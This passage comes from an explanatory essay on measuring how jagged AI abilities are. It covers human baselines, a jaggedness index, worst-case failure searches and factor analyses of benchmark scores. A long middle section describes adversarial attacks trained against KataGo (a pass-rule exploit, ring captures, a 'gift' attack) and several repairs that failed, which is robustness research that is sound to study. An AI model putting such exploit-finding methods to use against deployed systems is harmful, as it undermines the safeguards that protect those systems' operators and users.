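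The same thing happens with real scores. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AwarenessBench*, tested 18 language models, the newest of them from 2025, on 15 mental functions, such as knowing the limits of one's own knowledge and working out what someone else believes. They gave a shorter version with 13 of the functions to 36 people. The best model scored 66.8 overall and a group of engineers scored 66.7, which looks like a tie. But the top model scores beat all three human groups on nine functions and failed to do so on the other four. (With only 12 people in each group, the difference of 0.1 is meaningless anyway.)

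Merging also assigns weights that may be unintended. Li and colleagues sort the 15 functions into four groups and count each group equally. Metacognition has three functions and the other groups have four each, so each metacognitive function counts for a third more than a function in any other group.

A category with a precise-sounding name can still hide differences in performance. The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) consists of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of colored grids and applies it to a new grid. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, has since added two harder tests under the same name, and the third test consists of games without instructions. In November 2026, according to ARC Prize, a model called Inkling 2 Small scored 96.5% on the first test, 81.7% on the second and 2.55% on the third. An evaluator who reports a single result for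 "abstract reasoning" could therefore show either a great strength or an almost total failure, depending on which test they use.

The same set of puzzles can be used for several different tests. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) compares people with models on ARC-style puzzles, which the models received as text or as images, with or without programming tools. Anyone who calls all of these tests "visual reasoning" has to explain why the term applies to a model that received only text.

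### Average adults or experts

Evaluators compare the system's performance with that of a group of people, called the human baseline. Morris and colleagues consider two main options, a representative sample of adults and a sample of experts. Average adults are easier to recruit, and researchers may already have data on them. Experts are the better comparison where safety or jobs are at stake. For example, a bank worried about AI hackers gains little from knowing that a model hacks better than the average adult.

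Burnell and colleagues take a middle course, proposing to compare systems with a representative sample of adults who have finished at least upper secondary school, because practical work draws on knowledge that people usually acquire through education. A system's score on each faculty is the percentage of this sample that it outperforms. They caution that even a system at the 99th percentile on all ten faculties would need further study, since no practical sample is likely to include the full range of human ability. If one adult in 10,000 is outstanding at something, a random sample of 1,000 has only about a 10% chance of including such a person. A system could therefore outperform everyone in the sample and still be well behind the best people, so that result alone would not show that it is superhuman.

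Comparing a model with experts doesn't settle the standard either. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab lists two expert baselines for GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions. Experts in the test's original study scored 81.2%, PhD-level experts whom OpenAI recruited scored 69.7%, and skilled people from other fields scored 21.9%. A model that scores 75% is therefore above or below expert level depending on which experts the evaluator picks.

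The same group's results show that rankings can mislead when different people take different tests. The group placed AI models and groups of people on one scale of capability, and average people ranked above experts when every test was included. Average people had mostly taken common-sense tests, which people find easy and AI models found hard, while the experts had mostly taken difficult science tests. The group attributed this mainly to missing data and left eight such tests out of its main analysis.

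Phrases such as "humans can solve it" need the same care. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes how 458 members of the public played the unfamiliar games of the third ARC test. ARC Prize reports that humans can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two of the roughly ten people who tried each game completed it. In the results it published for 25 of the games, players succeeded in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. A system that completed 60% of the games would be far below the 100% reported for humans as a group, but ahead of the typical player.

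ARC Prize also changed its human standard after launching the test, which scores systems on how few actions they need. It originally compared them with the second-best player on each level, but switched to the median player because one lucky run could set the old standard. Scores rose by only half a percentage point, but full marks now require matching a much lower standard. The median covers only players who completed the level, so it is still a higher standard than the average person who tries the level would set.

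### The jaggedness index

People are also better at some tasks than others, and even the average ability of a large group varies from task to task. Morris and colleagues therefore call a system jagged only where its pattern of abilities differs from the human one. A system with the same strengths and weaknesses as people is smooth by this definition, however much its raw scores vary.

Their jaggedness index measures the departure. To calculate it, an evaluator converts each of the system's scores to a z-score, which is the number of standard deviations by which the score lies above or below the human average:

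*z* = (*x* − *μ*) / *σ*

Here *x* is the system's score, *μ* is the average of the human baseline, and *σ* is its standard deviation, which measures how widely people's scores spread around that average. The evaluator then clips the z-scores at a limit *C*. If *C* is 3, anything above 3 becomes 3 and anything below −3 becomes −3. Otherwise a single task at which machines are vastly better than people would swamp all the others. The index *J* is the standard deviation of the clipped z-scores across the *n* tasks, where *m* is their average:

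*J* = √( [(*z*₁ − *m*)² + … + (*z*ₙ − *m*)²] / *n* )

An index of zero means the system is equally far ahead of people, or equally far behind, on every task. The highest possible value is *C*.

Morris and colleagues illustrate the method with two Google models from 2025 and two tests. AIME is a 15-question mathematics contest for strong school students, and ARC-AGI-1 is the original set of ARC puzzles.

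| | AIME 2025 (out of 15) | ARC-AGI-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Human average | 6.24 | 64.2% |
| Standard deviation | 3.5 | 22.8 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro: score | 13.20 | 41% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro: z-score | 1.99 | −1.02 |
| Gemini 3 Pro: score | 14.25 | 75% |
| Gemini 3 Pro: z-score | 2.29 | 0.47 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro's average z-score is 0.49. Each of its two z-scores is 1.50 away from that average, so its index is 1.50. Gemini 3 Pro has an average of 1.38 and an index of 0.91, so it is both better and more even. It improved on both tests, but much more on the visual puzzles, where Gemini 2.5 Pro was weak.

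The index corrects for unevenness in human scores. A model that scored 60% on both tests would look perfectly even, but its index would be 0.49 because people find the AIME harder. A model that matched the human averages, about 42% and 64%, would have an index of zero.

### What the index leaves out

Morris and colleagues present the example only as an illustration, and two tests can't represent a system's abilities. With two tests, the index is half the gap between the z-scores. The index also changes with the number of tests. If an evaluator replaced the AIME with nine mathematics contests and Gemini 2.5 Pro had a z-score of 1.99 on each, the model's index would fall from 1.50 to 0.90 and its average would rise from 0.49 to 1.69. Splitting one category into more tests would make the same model look as smooth as its successor.

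The tests also have different ceilings. A perfect score has a z-score of 2.50 on AIME and 1.57 on ARC, so a system with perfect scores on both would still have an index of 0.47. According to ARC Prize, GPT-6.2, Claude Fable 5.2 and several versions of Gemini 4 have already reached 98.5% on the original ARC puzzles, equivalent to a z-score of 1.50. These models no longer have the weakness in the worked example, but the test has almost no room left to measure how far ahead they are.

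Clipping causes a similar loss on tests without a ceiling. If a system were 3 standard deviations above people at one task and 30 above them at another, clipping at 3 would make both z-scores 3 and the index zero. Morris and colleagues suggest tying the limit to a human mark such as the 99.9th percentile, which is a z-score of 3.1. Clipping is a sensible way to stop outliers from dominating a summary, but it removes the information most needed to judge whether a system's strengths outweigh its weaknesses, so evaluators should publish the unclipped scores as well. Burnell and colleagues' percentiles have the same problem, since every system that beats the whole sample gets the same rank.

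The human figures in the example are less reliable than they look. The ARC baseline comes from *H-ARC* (LeGris, Vong and colleagues, 2024), which recruited crowd workers online and gave most of them five puzzles each. Its standard deviation of 22.8 points measures how much success rates varied between the 400 puzzles, but a z-score needs the variation between people. The average also depends on how many attempts people had at each puzzle. It was 64.2% with three attempts, 60.2% with two and 47.8% with one. Using the figures for one attempt reduces Gemini 2.5 Pro's index from 1.50 to 1.14.

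Morris and colleagues also assume that human scores follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve when they translate z-scores into ranks. On that assumption, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score of 41% puts it in about the bottom 16% of people. But 16.7% of LeGris and colleagues' participants solved none of their puzzles, so the model outscored that many people even without counting those who solved one or two. A normal curve would also put about 6% of people at or above a perfect score, while 33.8% solved every puzzle they tried. Extreme results are more common on a test of only five puzzles, but the normal-curve figures are still a poor basis for ranking a model among people.

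The example also mixes its baselines. The contest's entrants are strong young mathematicians, whom Morris and colleagues treat as experts, while the puzzle solvers are ordinary crowd workers. Average adults would probably solve very few AIME questions, so comparing Gemini 2.5 Pro with them would almost certainly raise its mathematics score to the limit of 3 and its index to about 2.0. On ARC, the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab lists a score of 98% for a group of science and engineering graduates. Compared with theirs, Gemini 3 Pro's score of 75% is a weakness, although the worked example counts it as a strength.

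### A later measurement

A test from May 2026 provides a broader profile in z-scores. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Cognitive Age Alignment in Interactive AI Agents*, built ten web-based tasks modelled on a standard intelligence test for children. They told models to act like a child of a given age and compared the results with the norms for that age. Acting as a 16-year-old, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had these z-scores:

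| Ability | z-score |
|---|---|
| Verbal | +2.47 |
| Working memory | +4.47 |
| Visual and fluid reasoning | −3.20 |
| Processing speed | −2.13 |
| Overall | +0.20 |

The overall figure is that of a slightly above-average teenager, but a teenager is unlikely to have such a profile. With *C* set at 3, the index for the four abilities is 2.67, close to the maximum, and without clipping it would be 3.17. The age of the baseline matters just as much. When the model acted as a seven-year-old, its total score was nearly the same, but its overall z-score was +2.07.

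The exact values may be well off. The instruction to act like a child could have lowered the scores, although Shen and colleagues found that most models kept trying to answer correctly whatever age they were given. The tasks also differ from those in the clinical test that supplied the norms, and GPT-5.4 helped grade the open-ended answers, though human raters checked its grades. Such errors are unlikely to explain the whole gap of more than seven standard deviations between memory and visual reasoning, so the profile is good evidence that GPT-5.4 was very jagged by human standards. The models that have since replaced it may have different profiles.

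### Models with and without tools

An evaluator also has to decide what counts as the system. Morris and colleagues compare a model by itself with unaided people, and concede that this is a simplification because both normally use calculators, search engines and other tools. Burnell and colleagues would rather test the whole product with its built-in tools, because developers often don't disclose how the parts fit together and the bare model may behave quite differently from what customers use. But tools can change what a test measures. If a system looks up historical events on the internet, the test measures its ability to search instead of its memory. Burnell and colleagues would at least give the human participants the same tools.

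An evaluator could record the same model as weak or nearly perfect at unfamiliar games, depending on the supporting software. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores with two kinds of software. With the standard software, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it selects, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% at its highest effort setting and 17.5% at its low setting. With software that also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, it scored 98.6% and 98.0%.

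In a further trial, GPT-6 Astra could run code and wrote its own maze solvers and planning programs for the games. ARC Prize treats those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, because the human players had no code interpreter or scratch pad. That is right for comparing minds, but the result with tools is the relevant one for a claim about what a system can achieve in practice, and the fair comparison is then with a person who also has a computer.

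## Searching for failures that average scores miss

Most test scores are averages, and an average can be excellent while some of the results behind it are terrible. Suppose a test draws its items at random, picking item *i* with probability *p*ᵢ, and the system gets that item right with probability *a*ᵢ. The score then estimates

*A* = *p*₁*a*₁ + … + *p*ₙ*a*ₙ,

whereas the worst case is the smallest of the *a*ᵢ. An item that rarely comes up hardly affects *A*, even if the system fails it every time.

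A system that always fails one item in 10,000 and gets the rest right has an average score of 99.99%. On a test of 1,000 random items, it has about a 90% chance of getting full marks. But a company that sent it a million random requests would receive about 100 wrong answers, and anyone who discovered which items it fails could make it fail at will.

Running longer random tests is a slow way to find rare failures. After *n* items without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*, so ruling out a rate of one in a million takes about three million items. It usually takes less work to search for failures directly, either by changing problems that the system already solves or by training another program to defeat it.

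### Changing what shouldn't matter

Melanie Mitchell's essay in The Yale Review gives an example from researchers at Apple. A boy picks 44 kiwis on Friday and 58 on Saturday. On Sunday he picks twice as many as on Friday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are rather small. The total is 190, since small kiwis still count, but a solver who expects every number to be useful might subtract five. In 2025 every model the researchers tested did substantially worse on problems with irrelevant details like this than on the originals. Developers have since replaced those models, so the result illustrates the method but doesn't show how current systems perform.

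Irrelevant details distract people too, so a tester who wants to compare a system with people has to give the altered problems to both. A drop in the system's score is a weakness relative to people only if it is larger than the drop in people's scores.

Altered items can also expose a system that gets the right answers for the wrong reasons. Mitchell describes a program that classified photographs of skin lesions very accurately, partly because it had learned to treat a ruler in the picture as a sign of cancer, since doctors' photographs of malignant lesions often included one. More random photographs from the same collection would have confirmed the high score, because the program could still have relied on the rulers. A few pictures of harmless moles next to rulers could have revealed the problem.

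Testers can also look for failures on the easy questions in a subject. In the 2024 *Nature* paper *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou and colleagues tested several families of models on questions graded by how hard people find them. Larger models did better overall but still made mistakes at every level of difficulty, even the lowest. They were also less likely than earlier models to decline to answer, and more likely to give a plausible wrong answer instead.

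The newest model in that study was GPT-4, which is now several generations old. Mollick's impression that the remaining gaps in Claude Fable 5.2 were no longer simple errors suggests that the best models now make fewer such errors. But one person's trials can't establish that these errors are gone, for the same reason that a test of 1,000 items with no failures can't.

### Good on average, unreliable here

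Someone with a particular question wants to know how reliable the system is on that question, which may be very different from how reliable it is on average. The economist Joshua Gans built *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* around this difference. In the model, tasks lie along a line, with similar tasks close together. The AI has the correct answer at certain points, scattered at random, and estimates everything in between. If two neighboring known points are at *a* and *b*, the expected squared error at a task *x* between them is

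(*x* − *a*)(*b* − *x*) / (*b* − *a*).

The error is zero at the known points and largest halfway between them. Its average over the gap is one-sixth of the gap's length. Users know roughly how good the system is overall, but they can't see where the known points are.

Gans compares the known points to the supports of a bridge, with short spans of 2 meters alternating with long, dangerous ones of 8 meters. The average span is 5 meters, but a walker covers 80% of the distance on the long spans, so the average span they experience is 6.8 meters. A walker whose limit is an average of 6 meters would accept this bridge if they relied on the engineer's figure of 5 meters, although they would reject it based on the average they experience.

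The model also puts a value on using the system, which is 1 minus the expected squared error divided by *q*, a number that is larger when mistakes matter less. Not using the system is worth zero. Setting *q* at 1 puts the limit at 6 meters and gives these results:

| | Average span | Value per task |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark that counts every span once | 5 m | +0.17 |
| User who can't see the spans | 6.8 m | −0.13 |
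| User who sees the spans and uses only the short ones | 2 m | +0.13 |
| User who can't see the spans, with twice as many supports | 3.4 m | +0.43 |

The benchmark makes the system look worth using when, for someone who can't tell the spans apart, it isn't. The same system becomes useful once people can tell, even though it hasn't improved at all. (The +0.13 is an average over all tasks, including the 80% for which this user does without the system.)

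Doubling the number of supports shortens the spans to 1 and 4 meters. The system is now good enough to use blindly, but the long spans are still four times as long as the short ones, and users still spend 80% of their time on them. Gans offers this to explain why surprising failures persist while benchmark scores rise.

That last conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that new supports don't go where the bridge is weakest, which is why the spans keep their proportions. A developer who knew where the long spans were could train the system on those tasks first, making its abilities more even. The model is also purely theoretical. Gans chose a single line and a particular kind of random landscape to keep the mathematics tractable, and he didn't fit the model to any real system's errors.

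Even so, it shows how a system could have a smaller average error than a human expert and still be worse than the expert over long stretches of the line. The claim that the system is better on average would be true, but it would be of little help to someone whose task falls on one of those stretches.

### A weak player that beats KataGo

Deliberate searches for failure have produced their most striking results in the board game Go. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, usually 19 by 19. Connected stones of one color form a group, and a player captures an opposing group by filling every empty point next to it. In 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, four games to one, and most people then considered the contest between humans and machines over.

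In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. They chose it because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit. It was far stronger than any human, and it had trained by playing against itself, so it had always faced an opponent that was trying to win.

KataGo combines a neural network with a search. The network proposes moves and estimates the chance of winning, and the search uses this output to explore possible continuations. Researchers measure the amount of search in "visits" per move. Wang and colleagues estimated that KataGo with 4,096 visits is already much stronger than the best humans.

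Their attacker is a similar program, but it trained against a frozen copy of KataGo instead of itself and learned only from its own side's moves. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The researchers could run that network on any position but had no access to its weights. The attacker started out playing at random, so they first matched it with early, weak versions of KataGo, then with stronger ones as it began to win.

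The first attack exploited the rule that the game ends when both players pass. The attacker left a few stones inside KataGo's territory, and KataGo passed without removing them. Under the computer rules that KataGo used, it then got no points for that territory. The attacker won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, though its training used only about 0.13% as much computing power as KataGo's. The researchers stopped the attack with a simple rule that barred KataGo from passing while the result could still change, and the attacker then lost all 1,000 games.

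They then trained a new attacker against the patched program, and it found something much more serious.

| Version of KataGo | Visits per move | Games | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patched | No search | 1,048 | 100% |
| Patched | 4,096 | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| Original | 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| Original | 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| Original | 10 million | 50 | 72% |

More search helps KataGo, but not enough to be a practical defense. Ten million visits take over an hour per move, even on high-end consumer hardware.

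The new attacker leads KataGo into building a large ring of connected stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. KataGo's network badly misjudges how safe such rings are. For most of the game, it typically estimates KataGo's chance of winning at above 99%, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture.

The attacker is otherwise a poor player. *Human games*, a page of game records from the project, shows Tony Wang, one of the researchers and a novice at Go, beating it convincingly. So a novice beats the attacker, the attacker beats KataGo, and KataGo beats top professionals, who would easily beat the novice. No single scale of playing strength can represent that circle. Wang's win also shows that the researchers had not simply built a better Go program.

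### The amateur who copied the attack

People can use the trick without a computer's help. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the research team, learned it by studying the attacker's games. Choi's *Human Go Player Defeated Completely by AI*, whose title reverses the result, cites a Financial Times report that he won 14 of 15 games against KataGo. On a public Go server, he won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot unconnected to the researchers. He also won after giving it a nine-stone head start, which would make a human professional almost certain to beat anyone.

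Other Go programs have the same weakness. Without further training, the attacker won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, both superhuman programs. Those rates are low, but remarkable for a player that loses to novices. Human players have since used ring attacks to beat both programs, as well as Sai and Tencent's FineArt.

Ordinary testing would very probably have missed the problem. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (2023) notes that the fatal positions rarely occur in games between people, although a simple strategy creates them reliably. In the notation above, *p*ᵢ was tiny for these positions until somebody had a reason to create them. KataGo had been public since 2019 and many professionals practiced with it, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited either weakness before.

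### Three attempts at a repair

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions with a ring attack already under way. The original attacker eventually lost all 50 games against a retrained KataGo that used only 32 visits per move. But after Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further, it used a slightly different ring to win 47% of games against the retrained program at 4,096 visits per move.

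Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, took on the repair as a research project. They wanted a program that didn't make losing blunders a human would avoid, and that nobody could reliably beat by training an attacker cheaply. They tested three defenses:

- **More practice with known attacks.** This is what KataGo's developers were doing. They kept adding positions as players and researchers found new ones.
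- **An arms race.** Over nine rounds, the defender trained until it could beat the latest attacker, and the attacker then trained against the improved defender.
- **A different kind of network.** KataGo's network is convolutional, which means that it builds up its view of the board from small neighborhoods. Its developer suspected that this was why it misjudged large rings. Tseng and colleagues trained a program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly.

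New attackers beat all three.

| Defender | Attack | Defender's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After the arms race | Ring, final attacker from the race | 65,536 | 42% |
| After the arms race | Ring, new attacker | 512 | 81% |
| After the arms race | Ring, same new attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
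| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

They estimate that the December 2023 version is superhuman at 64 or more visits, and even the smallest search in the table is far above that. In the new "gift" attack, KataGo needlessly gave away two stones. A rule against repeating an earlier position then stopped it from taking the attacker's stone in return, which revived one of the attacker's dead groups. KataGo had trained under that rule, and its network even received a signal marking the moves the rule forbids.

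The defenses helped somewhat. The new attacker that won 81% of games against the arms-race defender at 512 visits won only 4% when the defender searched eight times as much. Learning to resist a known attack also took relatively little computing power. In the arms race, training the attackers took 18 times as much as training the defender, so Tseng and colleagues think that a faster way of generating varied attacks might eventually produce a robust program. But none of their programs was as robust as a human. People find the differences between the rings subtle and defend against all of them about equally well, while each variation seemed to be a new problem for the network.

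The vision transformer also failed, so the type of network is unlikely to be the cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play instead. A program that plays only against itself faces an opponent with the same blind spots, so it gets little practice at defending them.

Adam Gleave, who worked on both papers, told Scientific American that if researchers can't fix the problem in Go, there is little prospect of soon fixing similar problems in chatbots, such as prompts that get around their safety rules. His worry is reasonable, but chatbots are only loosely comparable to Go programs. Language models learn mostly from human text rather than from games against themselves, and Wang and colleagues accept that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable.

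### Is KataGo still superhuman at Go?

KataGo is almost certainly superhuman against people who play normally. The best recent evidence is its July 2026 match against Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player. Shin began with a two-stone handicap worth about 17 points, according to the Chinese newspaper report *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (羊城晚报, 2026). He had five hours to think per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and couldn't calculate during his turns. He lost the first game badly and won the second by 4.5 points. The Korean journalist 권 (2026) reported in *AI 넘은 申의 한 수… ‘인간지능’ 희망을 봤다* that Shin won the third by 11.5.

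PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* presents Shin as the first human to defeat KataGo, overlooking Pelrine, whose achievement was very different. Shin won the second game by conventional means, choosing a long opening sequence that left little open space and then protecting his lead. KataGo still made up about 12 of the 17 points. Players with a lead take fewer risks, so the margin doesn't measure the difference in strength exactly, but it suggests he would have lost an even game. KataGo's narrow defeats under these conditions are therefore consistent with it being superhuman, though perhaps by less than its reputation implies.

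*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, an online explainer of the research, argues against calling the system superhuman on the grounds that strong human players beat the strongest AIs. The rules of Go don't require players to choose a style that suits their opponent. If a human champion lost 14 games out of 15 to an amateur using a known trick, and kept losing to variations of it after years of coaching, people would stop calling that player unbeatable.

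Pelrine needed no computer to beat KataGo once he had learned the strategy, and anyone can now study the published games. The fact that a computer found the strategy is therefore a weaker defense of KataGo than it seems. A program may be superhuman at a contest one year and not the next, without having changed, because people have learned something about it.

Gleave told Scientific American that his team had started to say "typically superhuman". David Wu, who created KataGo, prefers to call it "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases". Wu's wording is better because it separates two claims that both sides can accept. Some doubt remains about the worst cases today, because Tseng and colleagues tested attacks on versions up to May 2024 and the developers have kept training KataGo since. Given how the earlier repairs fared, it would be unwise to assume that the current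 version is safe until someone has trained a new attacker against it.

### What a failure implies for the claim

When people say a system "fails at" a task, they may mean that it can't do the task, that it does it unreliably, or that it fails only when an opponent chooses the input. A single wrong answer is consistent with all three, so testers need to investigate further before drawing a conclusion.

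A system is unable to do a task if it keeps failing after many attempts, with different wording and at its highest effort setting. Even then, the cause may be the supporting software, as it largely was for GPT-6 Astra's lower scores on ARC Prize's games. If people can do a task that the system really can't, then the system isn't better than people at every task. Looser claims may still hold, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that such a failure needn't mean the system lacks general intelligence.

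An unreliable system sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails at the same item. Suppose two systems both score 90% on a test of 100 problems. One fails the same ten problems every time, while the other can do all of them but has a one-in-ten chance of failing on each attempt. The tester has to repeat the test to tell them apart. If someone can check the answers, and the failures are independent, three attempts raise the second system's success rate to 99.9%, while the first stays at 90%. Without a way to check, taking the majority answer of three attempts still gives the second system about 97%.

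Whether unreliability counts against a claim of superhuman ability depends on how reliable the best people are at the same task and how many attempts the task allows. A model that proves a famous conjecture on its fiftieth try has still proved it, because a proof checker can discard the failed attempts, but a surgeon or an air traffic controller doesn't get 50 tries. An evaluator who calls a system superhuman at a task should therefore say how many attempts it had and who picked the best one.

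A failure that depends on an opponent barely affects claims about ordinary use. Professionals who use KataGo to analyze their games have little reason to worry about rings of stones. But such a failure can refute the claim that a system is superhuman at a contest, and many of the activities that make people worry about advanced AI, such as hacking, negotiation and war, are contests. Anyone making that claim therefore has to specify what the opponents know about the system and whether they can practice against a copy of it.

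The boundary between an inability and a weakness that only an opponent can exploit isn't sharp. KataGo's ring problem is a small inability, since its network misjudges such positions however they arise. In Gans's bridge picture, it is a long span where hardly anyone walks. It becomes a serious weakness because an opponent can steer the game into those positions.

People have exploitable weaknesses too. But nobody can play millions of practice games against an unchanging copy of a human player such as Lee Sedol, and a person who loses to a strange trick will be on guard the next time. The version of KataGo that Wang and colleagues attacked did not learn between games. Tseng and colleagues suggest defenses that update the program while attackers are still probing it, which would remove part of this human advantage.

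No search can cover every possible input, so a claim about worst cases is only as strong as the search behind it. Finding no failures means little if the testers tried a few hundred prompts by hand, and much more if they trained dedicated attackers with a large share of the computing power that went into the system. The ring attack on KataGo took about 14% of the computing power that went into KataGo.

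## Checking whether one number can describe the system

An evaluator who has tested a system on dozens of tasks and searched for the failures that averages hide has a long table of results. A single number can replace the table if a model's result on one test is a good guide to its results on the others, as it often is among AI systems.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared how pairs of tests in its database rank the same models. A rank correlation is 1 if two tests put the models in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. The median correlation across pairs was 0.73. It was 0.79 for tests of the same kind, such as two mathematics tests, and still 0.68 for tests of different kinds. A model's rank in coding is therefore a decent guide to its rank in mathematics.

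Release dates account for some of this agreement. A model from 2019 will score lower than one from 2025 on almost any test, so tests that cover many years of models tend to agree. Epoch AI warns that tests covering only recent models might agree less.

### Finding the common dimension

Two related methods measure how much of the variation in scores a single dimension can capture. In principal component analysis, the analyst first converts each score to the number of standard deviations it lies above or below the *model* average on that test. The first principal component is the weighted sum of these converted scores that varies most across models. The second is the weighted sum that captures the most remaining variation, and so on.

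The share of variance that the first component captures depends on how strongly the tests correlate. If there are *K* tests and every pair has the same positive correlation *r*, the share is

[1 + (*K* − 1)*r*] / *K*.

Ten unrelated tests give a share of 10%, while ten tests that all correlate at 0.73 give about 76%.

Factor analysis assumes that a few hidden abilities produce whatever the tests have in common, and that each test also measures something of its own. A test's loading is the strength of its link to one of these hidden abilities. If a single dimension accounts for much of the variation in scores, psychologists call it a general factor. Charles Spearman proposed one for people in 1904, after noticing that those who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others. According to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026), the first component typically accounts for 40–60%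 of the variance in human scores.

A general factor is a pattern in the scores that could have several causes. One underlying ability might influence every score, different tests might draw on overlapping skills, or developing one ability might help develop others. Psychologists still disagree about which explanation is right for people.

### From three factors to one

Early studies disagreed about how many dimensions are needed to describe language models' abilities. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) found three factors: comprehension, reasoning and language modeling (predicting text). BLOOM and GPT-NeoX ranked highest in language modeling but were mediocre at the other two. According to a later review, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), the study covered 29 models, comprehension was the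 largest factor, accounting for 33% of the shared variance, and the average correlation between tasks was only 0.56.

Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, analyzed a much larger sample of 591 models, using 12 tests. Their general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance, and the tests' average loading on it was 0.81. But one factor alone didn't fit the data well, so they added a weaker one for knowledge, reading and writing. They prefer the term "achievement" to intelligence, since the scores look more like accumulated knowledge than an ability to solve new problems.

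Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) analyzed 77 models in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* and also found that the first principal component reflected general ability. The second emphasized mathematics and coding, and the third mainly reflected programming.

More recent figures are higher. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one factor accounts for 75% of the variance in the scores of 156 models on ten tests. The paper presents this partly as a criticism of the tests, because many of them seem to measure the same thing.

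Krakauer's first component captures 90% of the variance, though for only 19 models and five tests. To check whether this merely reflects progress over time, he compared each model with the score expected for its release date. The share fell to 77%, so models that are good for their date on one test still tend to be good for their date on the others. He also argues that the general factor is breaking up as developers specialize. On four of the tests, it accounted for 92% of the variance among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64% among four later ones. This is very weak evidence, because random scores for four models on four tests would often produce a first component of around 60%.

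Krakauer also subtracts the general component and correlates the remaining scores. Seven of the ten correlations are negative, and the average is −0.24, which he takes as a sign of specialization. But the subtraction nearly guarantees an average close to −0.25, because the five tests have almost equal weights in the component and each model's remaining scores therefore sum to about zero. The correlations that stay positive are more informative. Competition mathematics still correlates with graduate-level science questions (+0.59), and school arithmetic with writing short programs (+0.53).

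### "Claudiness"

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports a principal component analysis in which the first component captures about half the variance in scores on tests created since 2023. The component's weights are all positive and fairly similar.

The second component gave high scores to models that are good at working through tasks on a computer but bad at vision and very hard mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all Claude models from Anthropic, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, so the author named the component "Claudiness". It was only borderline statistically significant. The remaining components looked like noise.

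The post describes two worlds that would produce such data. In the "deep" world, a single ability governs performance on unrelated tasks, so raising it improves everything. In the "contingent" world, abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want models that can do everything. Claudiness is slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models did not become exceptional at mathematics as a by-product.

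Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found in May that Claude's deficit in mathematics might be narrowing. In mathematics, Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were within one point of their overall level, while earlier Claude models had larger gaps. A second dimension that describes one company's priorities at one time is therefore unlikely to be a permanent feature of AI.

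Success in mathematics would justify Yudkowsky's alarm in the deep world, but in the contingent world it would reveal little about other abilities, as Mitchell believes. Existing test scores can't settle which world we are in, because developers train for most of the abilities that popular tests measure. The post suggests testing models on unusual tasks they haven't seen in training, but outsiders rarely know which tasks those are.

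### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index is the most prominent attempt to summarize an AI system's abilities in a single number. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) developed its method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* to compare models that had taken different tests. The first version used 179 models and 38 tests. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* now lists 59 tests and reports scores for 264 models.

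The index gives each model a capability *C* and each test a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the expected score as

1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−*α*(*C* − *D*)</sup>).

A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score 50%. The test's slope determines how fast scores rise around that point. The ARC puzzles and a machine-learning test called WeirdML have the same difficulty, 145.4, but ARC has a slope of 0.21 and WeirdML has a slope of 0.08, so a model needs about 13 more index points to go from 20% to 80% on ARC and about 35 on WeirdML.

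A computer estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from the observed scores. The current version also produces a range of plausible values for each. Because the scale has no natural zero or unit, Epoch AI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

The index describes the models' scores quite well. For tests with more than 40 results, Ho and colleagues' original version accounted for an average of 81% of the variation in scores. It also closely tracked a separate measure, the length of the software tasks that models can complete. This makes the index useful for following progress over years in which individual tests became too easy.

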